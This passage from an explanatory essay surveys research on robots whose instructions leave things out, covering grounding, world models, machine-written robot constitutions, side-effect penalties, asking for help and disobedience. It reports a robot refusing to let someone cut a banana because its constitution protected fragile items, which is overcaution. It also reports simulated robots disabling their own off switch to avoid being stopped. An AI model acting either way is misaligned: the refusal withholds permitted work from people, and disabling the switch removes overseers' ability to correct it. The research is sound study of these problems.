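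The result matters less for a robot than it might seem, because the ratings concern what an experience is like for people. A model could do very badly on the torso ratings and still correctly predict that a tilted cup will spill. The gap may also be easy to narrow. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that one recent study found that further training on some of the human ratings improved a model's performance substantially.

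There is also good evidence that text carries a lot of physical structure. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed place names into language models, recorded the numbers inside the networks, and fitted a simple linear formula that turned those numbers into latitude and longitude. The formula also worked for places not used to fit it. Other researchers have recovered relations between colours from text-trained models, and the positions of pieces from a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Geography shapes text because people write about towns on the same railway line or the same coast. A network that gets better at predicting the text can therefore end up with an approximation of the geography.

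A formula of this kind shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it when it should. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found a large difference between the two in *The Grounding Gap*. They gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, a list of 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into categories, such as sensory properties, emotions, social matters and word associations, and compared the mix for each word with the mix in people's answers. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The best model reached about 0.37, while two groups of people compared with each other would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

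When the researchers instead named a dimension and asked for a rating, the best model reached about 0.76 against a human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did score higher. So the models could supply the information on request but didn't produce it unprompted the way people do. The words in the first test were abstract, like "justice", so that test doesn't directly show how a model would handle a concrete word like "gravy". Still, Dennett's robot had the same trouble, since it would presumably have answered a question about the bomb correctly if anyone had asked.

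### Grounding by degrees

In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong (2020) treats grounding as a practical matter that varies with the context, so "is it grounded?" may be a bad question. He imagines a detailed encyclopedia in Linear A, a Cretan script that nobody can read. The encyclopedia is useless until somebody finds a short text in both Linear A and English, which lets people read the facts in it. A book of random symbols could be just as long, but a key that turned it into facts would have to contain all those facts itself. The encyclopedia needs only a short key because its writer knew the world that its readers live in.

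Patterns among symbols can help reveal what the symbols stand for. Suppose "gavagai" means either rabbit or cooked meal, and "snark" probably means fur. If "snark" nearly always appears where "gavagai" does, then "gavagai" probably means rabbit. A network could use such patterns to learn about the world from text alone, and a few captioned images could serve as the short key.

Armstrong therefore wants to ask what a machine's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts. For example, someone standing in a room usually knows how many people are in it, but might miscount if the light is poor and one of the "people" is a very convincing robot. In another example, "gavagai" might mean "white rabbit" to someone who has seen only white rabbits, or it might mean "rabbit" while she also believes that all rabbits are white. Her behavior can't show which meaning she has in mind until she encounters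 a brown rabbit.

This argument applies well to robots. A robot that has always seen papers go into the bin may have learned "paper is rubbish" or "paper nobody wants is rubbish", and both rules lead to the same behaviour until it has to deal with a paper someone wants, such as the tax form. Armstrong also predicted that GPT models would level off near human ability, because they could do well enough with a simpler model of how people write, without any physics. That prediction was about systems trained to continue text. Present systems also learn from images and from trial and error, so they don't test it cleanly.

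### The case for world models

Some leading researchers think text is the wrong place to start. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, often compares a language model with a child of four. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, that comes to

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

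which is about as much data as all the text in a large model's training, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. LeCun concludes that machines should learn mainly from watching. They should build a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the machine's own actions. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the company World Labs, made a similar case in a 2025 essay on spatial intelligence. She described language models as wordsmiths in the dark, and pointed out that even models trained on images did badly at estimating distances and sizes or at imagining an object turned round.

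*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from LeCun's former group at Meta, shows what such a model can do for a robot. The network first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and then from under 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To plan, the robot tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\; \bigl\| P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, z) - z_g \bigr\|$$

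Here $z$ is the network's summary of the current camera image, $P$ is the predicted summary after the actions, and $z_g$ is the summary of a *picture* of the goal. With this method, robot arms could pick up and place simple objects in laboratories that were not in the network's training data.

The goal picture is a new kind of instruction, but it specifies too much. The sentence "Clear the table" leaves nearly everything open, while a photograph of a cleared table fixes even the position of the chairs and the light from the window. The robot's summary of the picture may discard some of these details, but the person who took the photograph cannot indicate which ones matter.

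This suggests that the best reply to LeCun and Li is Wentworth's argument that software that predicted the world perfectly would still have to be told what people want from it. LeCun and Li are probably right that video teaches physics better than text does, and a robot that can foresee the vase falling has a great advantage over one that can't. But a film of someone binning one sheet and keeping another doesn't usually show why. Text is full of reasons, complaints and apologies, and people rarely write at length about things nobody cares about. A robot may therefore learn much more about people's wishes from a byte of text than from a byte of video, which weakens the comparison with the child, who also hears parents talk. A household robot seems to need both kinds of learning, and most builders now combine them.

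### Three ways to fill in "clear the table"

A language model can choose a robot's next step from a list of skills. Google's *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) scores each skill $o$ by combining the probability that the language model assigns to it as the next step of the instruction $\ell$ with the probability that the robot will succeed at it in the present state $s$.

$$\text{score}(o) = p(o \mid \ell)\; p(\text{success} \mid s, o)$$

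Suppose the language model gives "pick up the plate" 0.6, "wipe the table" 0.3 and "pick up the vase" 0.05, and the robot's chances of success are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.42, 0.27 and about 0.05, so the robot picks up the plate and leaves the vase alone. Nobody mentioned the vase, but the model's training text supplied what the instruction left out. Now suppose a heavy bowl is sitting on the plate, which cuts the chance of picking up the plate to 0.1. The plate's score drops to 0.06, and the robot starts wiping the table with the dishes still on it. The formula accounts for what people usually do next and what the arm can manage, but not for the damage a step would cause.

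A model can also write a program, the approach of *Code as Policies* (2022). Instead of the programmer's loop that put everything on a tray, it might produce this:

```
for thing in objects_on(table):
    if is_dish(thing) and not in_use(thing):
        pick_up(thing)
        place_in(thing, sink)
```

The model added two sensible conditions. Its code also puts the leftovers in the sink with the plate, though an owner who can read code could at least find that out beforehand. The lines don't show how `in_use` treats a full glass left by someone who has stepped outside.

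A vision-language-action model leaves nothing of this kind to read. In a simple version, its training adjusts the network's internal numbers $\theta$ to make the movements in a collection of human demonstrations as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \log p_\theta(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

As before, $A_t$ are the movements, $I_t$ the images, $\ell_t$ the words and $q_t$ the positions of the joints and gripper. In this network, "clear the table" stands for whatever the demonstrators did when given those words in similar-looking scenes. If they left the vases standing, the robot probably will too.

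Developers usually start with a network already trained on text and pictures from the web, which helps it fill gaps in the demonstrations. Google's *RT-2* (2023) could obey "pick up the extinct animal" by reaching for a toy dinosaur, although no robot demonstration had taught it about extinction. Tax forms are rare in recordings of table clearing but common on the web, so a robot with this training is more likely to handle one correctly than a robot following any list of rules.

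### Does the robot still listen?

With this training formula, if every training scene comes with only one instruction, the network can predict the movements from the picture alone and need not learn to use the words.

Two sets of tests suggest that this happens. Both start from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks on which several vision-language-action models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed things such as the camera angle, the lighting, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Some success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, mostly to the camera or the arm. Rewording the instruction did little harm because, as further experiments showed, the models largely ignored it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found models that kept reaching for the usual spot after the target object had been replaced with something irrelevant,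 and that made the same movements when the instruction was gibberish.

These models were trained on a small set of simulated scenes, so the tests don't show that every such robot ignores its instructions. Shi and colleagues' table-clearing robot responded to corrections during a job, and training with many instructions for each scene encourages a network to use the words. But a robot can have an excellent success rate without using its instructions, and an owner who always asks for the usual thing wouldn't notice.

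Language models that give a robot high-level commands have a different weakness. *Butter-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2025) put them in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and tested them on tasks involved in delivering butter in an office. For example, the robot had to work out which package probably contained the butter, and make sure that the person had taken the butter before it drove off. The driving commands were simple, so the test mostly measured judgment. People who controlled the same robot averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 scored lower. The models struggled most with planning multi-step routes and with social understanding. A version of Gemini trained specially for reasoning about physical tasks did no better.

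All of these models are now old. The newer agent that Mao and colleagues tested in 2026 did better at inferring an unstated target than at the physical work, but their tests differ too much from Butter-Bench to compare the results directly.

### Rules written by machines

A robot that uses its training to fill in what its instructions omit may do so badly, so some developers add written rules again. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a set of rules a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. It is plain text placed before every request to the model. They built the ASIMOV benchmark to test how well models and constitutions match human judgments about which instructions are undesirable.

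To create dangerous scenes without endangering anyone, the researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, built one part of the benchmark from ordinary pictures of homes and offices. A model proposed a hazard for each picture, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. The model then wrote situations and instructions to go with the picture. The instruction "Grasp the chainsaw for cutting the leg of the table" might be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Another part of the benchmark came from American hospital reports on injuries. People then voted on a sample of the instructions to determine the right answers.

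For each imagined accident, the model also wrote a rule that would have prevented it, and a program assembled the rules into constitutions. To find gaps, the model invented a case where a rule failed, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the model added that the robot should minimize harm. Cyc's staff wrote such exceptions by hand for decades, but the model writes them in minutes.

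The table gives some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the last column, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but to keep obeying its constitution.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two "good person" rules, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
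| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a best result of 84.3%, the average of the last row. In ordinary use, though, the 128 rules did slightly worse than the two short ones, and either constitution scored only four or five points higher than no rules at all. Even that comparison is rough, because a model without a constitution has to answer a vaguer question. Most of the common sense was already in the network. The long list helped mainly when something had corrupted the network's judgment, because a rule like "do not leave the fenced area" needs much less interpretation than "do what a good person would do".

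Amending didn't always help either. On the combined measure, it raised the score of one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6% but lowered that of the Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. More rules also brought new mistakes, as when the model refused during a live demonstration to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. The researchers conclude that no constitution can be perfect, because nobody can fully predict the future, and that a robot needs common sense to interpret its rules.

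They also describe a limit that no rule can remove. Someone orders a robot to deliver the cake it is carrying on its back, but the package is a bomb. If the robot has only the text of the order, it can't distinguish this case from one where the package is a cake. This is the cell test again, applied to the machine's inputs. Only another sensor or a trustworthy source of information would help.

*SciFi-Benchmark*, a companion study (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), took its dilemmas from fiction. A language model recalled decisions by robots and computers in 824 books, films and other works, and wrote alternatives to each. The decisions in the original stories agreed with people's judgments only 21.2% of the time. The model agreed with them 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one. These figures are based on 264 answers that people had labelled, and many of the choices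 are easy, such as whether to launch a nuclear war. The original decisions also score low partly because the plots depend on machines going wrong.

Both benchmarks have a more serious limitation, which is that the model only has to answer whether a described action is undesirable or breaks a rule. Chlapanis and colleagues found models good at direct questions like this, but a robot in a kitchen has to notice the problem without being asked. Designers can have a second model check every step, and Sermanet and colleagues recommend an independent "safety brain" that does this. But the second model can judge a step only from the first model's description and the camera images, so a step such as "Pick up the paper" will usually pass.

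### Where the omissions go

Suppose a situation comes up on a fraction $q$ of evenings, and a robot's training includes $n$ evenings chosen at random. The chance that the training contains no example of it is

$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-qn}$$

If a robot learns from 10,000 evenings of clearing tables, a situation that comes up once in 1,000 evenings has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being missed. Nobody has to think of it or write it down, which is a real advance over relying on rule-writers, who could forget even common things. But a situation that comes up once in 100,000 evenings has a 90% chance of being absent, and among 1,000 robots that each clear one table a night, one will meet it about every 100 days on average.

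What the robot then does depends on how the network generalizes. It may do well, as with the toy dinosaur, because the web supplied what the demonstrations lacked, but this is hard to know in advance. An owner can quickly spot the missing exception in "put papers in the bin", but she can't read 10,000 evenings of recordings, let alone the web, and even a complete list of what they contain wouldn't show what the network had learned from them. Testers would need about 300,000 evenings to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-100,000 situation. They could stage it sooner, but only if somebody thought of it first, and the original difficulty was thinking of every situation.

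Constitutions should help here because people can read and correct them, which Sermanet and colleagues give as a main reason for having them. But their highest-scoring constitution is roughly 50,000 words long, and an owner who read all of it would still have to notice what it left out.

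## Can a robot act well when it knows its instructions are incomplete?

An owner can be fairly sure that a robot's instructions have gaps, even without being able to find them. Several research groups have designed robots to make the same assumption. These robots treat an instruction as evidence of what people want, and then act cautiously, look for more evidence or ask.

### An objective written for dirt and grass

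*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the situations a designer had in mind. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and lawns, so she writes an objective that rewards reaching the target and discourages driving on grass. The objective works well on maps of dirt and grass, but Alice never thought about lava, so a robot that follows the objective literally may drive straight through lava.

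In inverse reward design, the robot instead assumes that Alice probably chose an objective that led to good behaviour *on the maps she had in mind*. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote for dirt, grass and so on, $w^*$ the weights that express what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ the setting she was thinking of. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\bigr)$$

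Here $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each thing the robot would meet on average if it followed $\tilde w$ on those maps, such as steps on dirt and steps on grass. The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is therefore what that behaviour would really be worth to Alice, and $\beta$ is larger the better the robot thinks she is at writing objectives. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate $w$:

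$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\bigr)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is how plausible the robot found $w$ before seeing Alice's objective, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the top of the fraction over all the objectives she could have written. Her maps had no lava, so the entry for lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whichever objective she chose, and changing the lava weight in $w$ doesn't change the top or bottom of the fraction. So the robot can learn from Alice's objective how she feels about grass, but not how she feels about lava.

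Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot safe. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and thinks each step on lava could add −10, 0 or +10 points, with equal probability. A short route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a long one takes nine steps, all on dirt.

| Extra value of a lava step | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −9 |
| 0 | −6 | −9 |
| +10 | 14 | −9 |
| Average | −6 | −9 |

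A robot that maximizes its average reward takes the short route through the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it compare the worst case for each route instead. The worst case is −26 through the lava and −9 around it, so the robot goes around.

In the simulated grids, lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. The cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one, even when it had no category for lava and only 50 raw numbers describing each square. The robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

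If the designer had thought only of plates and wrappers, a robot like this would probably leave the tax form on the table, but it might leave an unfamiliar kind of plate there too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. They also found that someone has to choose what counts as zero reward, because rewards are relative and this choice affects which plan has the best worst case. If the starting position counts as zero, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. Setting zero at the average of the training maps worked best in their tests, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

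The method needs more information than an ordinary owner provides. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer's objective, the alternatives she could have written and the behaviour each would produce are all known. But an owner who tells a robot to clear her dinner table leaves no record of the tables she was imagining. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) also object, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, that the method relies on the objective being correct in the setting for which the designer wrote it. The bonus that taught a simulated arm to turn over a Lego brick failed in the setting it was written for.

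### What counts as a change?

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to charge the robot for side effects directly, without listing them. At each step the robot receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - c\; d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a *baseline* state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the real state has departed from it, and $c$ sets the price. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the charge. A robot that crosses a room gains only a moment by walking through a vase, so it should go round.

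The obvious baseline is the room as the robot found it. In one test, set in a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, and the robot only has to walk to a goal. With this baseline and a measure of lost possibilities, the robot takes the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore the room to its original state once the customer has eaten the sushi.

Another baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case, so the robot leaves it alone. But in a second test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot's job is to take it off. An intact vase now counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

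The baseline that worked in both tests compares the present with what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The program also follows both possibilities into the future to catch delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can fail too, for example when the robot is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Coffee would spill in the crash anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling it.

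The designer must also decide what $d$ measures. One simple choice is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline state. But a robot that has broken one vase can't get back, and neither can one that has broken a hundred, so the two pay the same. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states have become harder to reach:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal S} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\bigr)$$

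$\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. In the simplest version, which assumes a predictable world, $R(x;y)$ is 1 if the robot can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it can't. Suppose the world consists of three vases, each whole or broken, which gives eight states. Breaking one vase puts four of those states out of reach, so $d$ is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875.

The penalty rises with the damage, but it is the same whether the first vase broken is an heirloom or an empty jam jar. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by importance, perhaps with weights learned from people. Somebody then has to convey what matters, which is part of the problem the penalty was supposed to avoid. Choosing a baseline brings back another part, because the baseline determines which events the robot is responsible for.

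The penalty is still useful, because a designer who has chosen a baseline and a measure doesn't have to think of every object. In a third test, the robot took a slightly longer path to avoid pushing a box into a corner, where the box would have been stuck, although the robot's reward contained nothing about corners. But the exact method compares all pairs of states. That is possible on a small grid, but a kitchen has far too many states to compare.

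### Clues in the room

People's homes contain evidence of what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The robot considers many possible sets of preferences $\theta$ and, for each, all the ways a person with those preferences might have behaved before it arrived. It then picks the preferences under which the room as it now stands, $s_0$, is most likely:

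$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \ln \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

Suppose a vase stands in a hallway. A person who didn't care about it would have a 10% chance of knocking it over each day, and a person who did care would never knock it over. If nobody cared, the vase would still be whole after 30 days with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. A robot that began with even odds that somebody cared should be about 96% sure of it after finding the vase intact. A vase in a corner where nobody walks would stay whole whether or not anybody cared, so the robot learns nothing from finding it intact.

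Shah and colleagues tested robots whose objectives left out something Alice wanted. They compared their method with a robot that followed its objective literally and with two robots that were penalized for side effects, one for any change from the starting state and the other for closing off possibilities.

| Test | Literal | Any change | Lost possibilities | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
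| Avoid a vase that Alice has walked round | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pick apples, as Alice had been doing | no | no | no | yes |
| Give the train a new battery | no | no | no | yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | no | yes | yes | no |

The robot penalized for any change immediately broke the train to keep it from moving. The penalties also discouraged the robots from using up a spare battery. But the robot that inferred Alice's wishes saw that a battery was missing and the train was running, and concluded that she wanted the train to run.

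The robot broke the distant vase because none of Alice's sensible routes went near it. It spared the vase when it had less information. If it didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she wanted it that way.

Krakovna and colleagues expect this method to interfere with other people's activities because it uses the starting state as a baseline. The toy train is some evidence against that, since the inferring robot let it run. But the train keeps returning to where it started, so the result may not apply to things that don't return, such as a piece of sushi.

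The method assumes that the robot knows exactly how its world works, and the researchers wrote the list of relevant features by hand. The robot could also see the dirty plates the family left on the dinner table and conclude that the family likes having them there. Shah and colleagues recognize that the inferred preferences usually favour leaving things as they are, while an instruction is meant to change them. They add the preferences and the instruction together, and they had to tune how much each counts.

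How much a robot can infer from a room about what people want depends on the object. A half-finished jigsaw is strong evidence that somebody wants it left alone, because hundreds of pieces almost never fit together by chance. But a tax form and an advertising leaflet can lie on the table in the same way, so the robot may not be able to tell from their position which one somebody wants to keep.

### Two bowls and a microwave

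The robot could also ask about the paper. A robot that asked about everything would be useless, though, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model suggests four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence, and the robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the robot does it, and if more remain, it asks the person to choose.

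Suppose the plastic bowl scores 0.48, the metal bowl 0.41, a third option 0.08, a fourth 0.03 and a fifth almost nothing. A robot that always chose the highest-scoring option would pick the plastic bowl and be right, but by a margin of only 0.07. With a threshold of 0.3, two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. With a threshold of 0.45, it would go ahead without asking, and with 0.05 it would offer three choices.

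KnowNo sets the threshold with *conformal prediction*. The researchers collect example situations, typically 400, and label the right option in each. If they want the robot to succeed 85% of the time, the basic rule picks the highest threshold that the model's confidence in the right option reaches in at least 341 of the 400. They then lower it a little to allow for an unlucky set of examples. In new situations of the same kind, the right option will reach the threshold at least 85% of the time. This is true even if the model's confidences are badly wrong, because the threshold is based on how confident the model was in the right options in the examples.

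Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with two alternatives on real robots. One was a simpler rule that keeps the most likely options until their confidences add up to a fixed total, and the other was a robot that never asks. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. A mobile robot worked in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

| Test | Rule | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
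|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The questions clearly helped, and KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan. In the kitchen it completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee doesn't cover camera or arm errors. It also asked for help in two trials out of three, and an owner would probably rather do the task herself than answer that often. A robot at home might ask less, though, because the researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. With a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, KnowNo also reached the target in a version of the kitchen test without the real robot, but it needed help 86% of the time.

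The guarantee is an average over situations like the examples. If important papers come up in 1% of them, the robot could throw the papers away every time and still succeed in 85% of situations. If the model were confident that papers are rubbish, the robot would do this without asking. The guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly and the model's input text to mention the relevant objects. The fifth option allows for some omissions, but only if the model gives it enough confidence.

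### Questions from a failed proof

An older approach uses logic to generate the robot's questions. The warehouse robot's engineers had to work out for themselves that their specification should rule out moving walls. In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017) had a robot ask its user instead.

Their software translates a spoken instruction such as "pick up the blue cube" into temporal logic and tries to construct a controller that works whatever the surroundings do. If it can't, it adds what the robot can see at the start and tries again. If that fails too, it works out a sequence of events that would defeat the robot, such as the blue cube disappearing. From this it derives an assumption that would prevent the defeat:

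$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\;\mathrm{Seen}(\text{blue cube})$$

or: at every moment, the robot will see a blue cube then or later. The robot puts this to the user as "Will the blue block remain within reach?" If she agrees, the software adds the formula to the specification and tries once more.

The user can answer the robot's questions without knowing formal logic, and the robot asks only about things that could stop it from finishing. Boteanu and colleagues collected 60 written instructions for sorting and stacking cubes, and their model translated 42 of them completely. It had trained on the same 60, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They also ran the system on a real robot, but the 42 out of 60 doesn't measure how well people answered the robot's questions.

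A user who says yes without thinking gives the robot a false assumption, and the result is the same as with the worn brake in Jackson's lift. The method also can't find an omission if the robot can complete the task without the missing information. For example, a robot can clear the table even if it puts a hand-painted plate in the dishwasher, so it would never ask about the plate.

More recent work looks at what the robot can learn from people over time. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tests whether a simulated robot can pick up unstated preferences from three recordings of past behaviour. The robot is then given a new scene and an instruction that leaves something out. The 290 preferences include filling a cup only halfway, keeping perishable food in the fridge and wiping surfaces before putting things on them. The recordings show several habits at once, so the robot must also work out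 which one matters for the new instruction.

In *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025), the robot may not even know the words in its instructions. A teacher tells it to put the two granny smiths in a basket, but it has never come across that name for an apple. It points to a Bramley and asks whether that is one, and the teacher says no. It then picks up a golden delicious, and she corrects it and names the variety. Finally, it asks her to show it the granny smiths and puts them in the basket. The exchange adds two new words to its vocabulary.

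The robot weighs how much effort answering would take the teacher against how bad a mistake would be. It also draws conclusions from small words. If the teacher refers to "the one red cube", the robot infers that nothing else on the table is a red cube. In the experiments, robots that reasoned this way learned faster than those that didn't. However, they depend on the teacher to mention the new idea or to notice when they do something wrong.

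### When should a robot disobey?

A robot that can infer what people want may sometimes conclude that an order is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

In their model, the person knows her own preferences but sometimes gives the wrong order. The chance that she orders action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to

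$$\exp\bigl(Q(s,a;\theta)/\beta\bigr)$$

$Q$ is the value of the action given her preferences $\theta$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more often she makes mistakes, whereas in inverse reward design a larger $\beta$ meant a more competent designer. The robot estimates $\theta$ from all her orders so far and does what seems best for her.

Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model is correct and the robot makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes, because otherwise the first robot would sometimes disobey. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying her, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

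Suppose that on 19 evenings an owner has told her robot to wash a kitchen knife by hand, and tonight she tells it to put the knife in the dishwasher. If the robot counts all 20 orders equally, it will estimate that washing by hand is better by about $2.9\beta$ (the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.9), and it will disobey tonight's order. Disobeying protects the knife if she was tired and forgot that its handle is wooden.

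But tonight's knife might be a new one made entirely of steel. If the robot's model contains only "knife" and not what the handle is made of, it will treat a sensible order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where a robot whose model lacked features that mattered to the person obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. It is safer to give a robot too many features than too few, because irrelevant extra features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient at first, and it still learned to do as well as possible in the end.

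They also found a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. For the first ten orders, the robot obeys while checking, for each order separately, whether any weighting of the features it knows could make that order the best choice. If the model is adequate, such a weighting should nearly always exist. If there often isn't one, the person must care about something that isn't in the model, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

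Ten orders may not be enough at home. If the owner buys her steel knife in the second month, the robot can't learn from the first ten orders that handles matter. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should for now lean towards obedience, which seems sensible, since an owner can correct her own bad order more easily than a robot's wrong theory about her. But obedience doesn't help with what she never mentioned, so an obedient robot could still break a vase on its way to the kitchen.

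### Possibilities the robot can't represent

A robot can be uncertain only about possibilities that its model can represent. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For a possibility $h$ and some evidence $e$,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

If $P(h)$ is zero at the start, it stays zero whatever the robot observes, and a possibility missing from the model has no $P(h)$ to update. A robot that has never considered that handles might matter therefore has no uncertainty about them and is confident about knives.

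The lava test showed that this limit is not absolute. A robot can be wary of something for which it has no category, as long as its raw sensor readings are unusual and its model allows those readings to matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where the second condition fails. If the robot describes each kind of ground only by its amounts of red, green and blue, and its candidate objectives are weighted sums of those amounts, then probably none of them matches what Alice wants. If nothing in the readings is unusual, as when a package that should hold a cake holds a bomb, the robot has no cue to be cautious.

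No model has to be final. Rubavičius's robot learned about apples it had no word for, and engineers could add a feature for handles after the first ruined knife. Extending a model after a mistake works well when the first mistake does little harm, but less well when it is a fire or when nobody notices it and so nobody extends the model.

People can also interrupt the robot without first working out what it overlooked, but its other incentives may lead it to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues tested robots that could disable their own off switch to reach their goal without being stopped. When the penalty was measured against a baseline of doing nothing, robots penalized only for losing possibilities disabled the switch, because staying on gave them more possibilities. Robots penalized for gains as well left it alone, but that kind of penalty can also discourage useful changes. Similarly,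 the guarantee that repeated correction can protect the things an objective omits held only if the robot left people able to correct it.

Somebody also has to see the mistake in time to stop it. A robot arm can drop a tax form into the recycling in a second or two while its owner is looking for a dishcloth. A slower arm would give her more time, however the robot classified papers, but she would still have to be watching.

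## Can a restricted setting, a proof or a physical limit make up for an incomplete description?

Slowing the arm is one of several safeguards that don't depend on the robot understanding the scene. Engineers can restrict where a machine operates, prove something about how it will behave there, or build it so weak and slow that most of its mistakes don't hurt anyone. With such safeguards, factories have run on very sparse descriptions for decades, which is the best evidence for the view that a description need only be adequate for its purpose.

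### Making the assumption true

A large factory robot can kill a person, and many have no sensor that could detect one. Engineers put the robot behind a fence and wire the gate so that opening it stops the arm. They write the robot's program on the assumption that nobody is within reach, and the fence makes this true. The program therefore needs no predicate for "person", only terms for joint angles and car doors.

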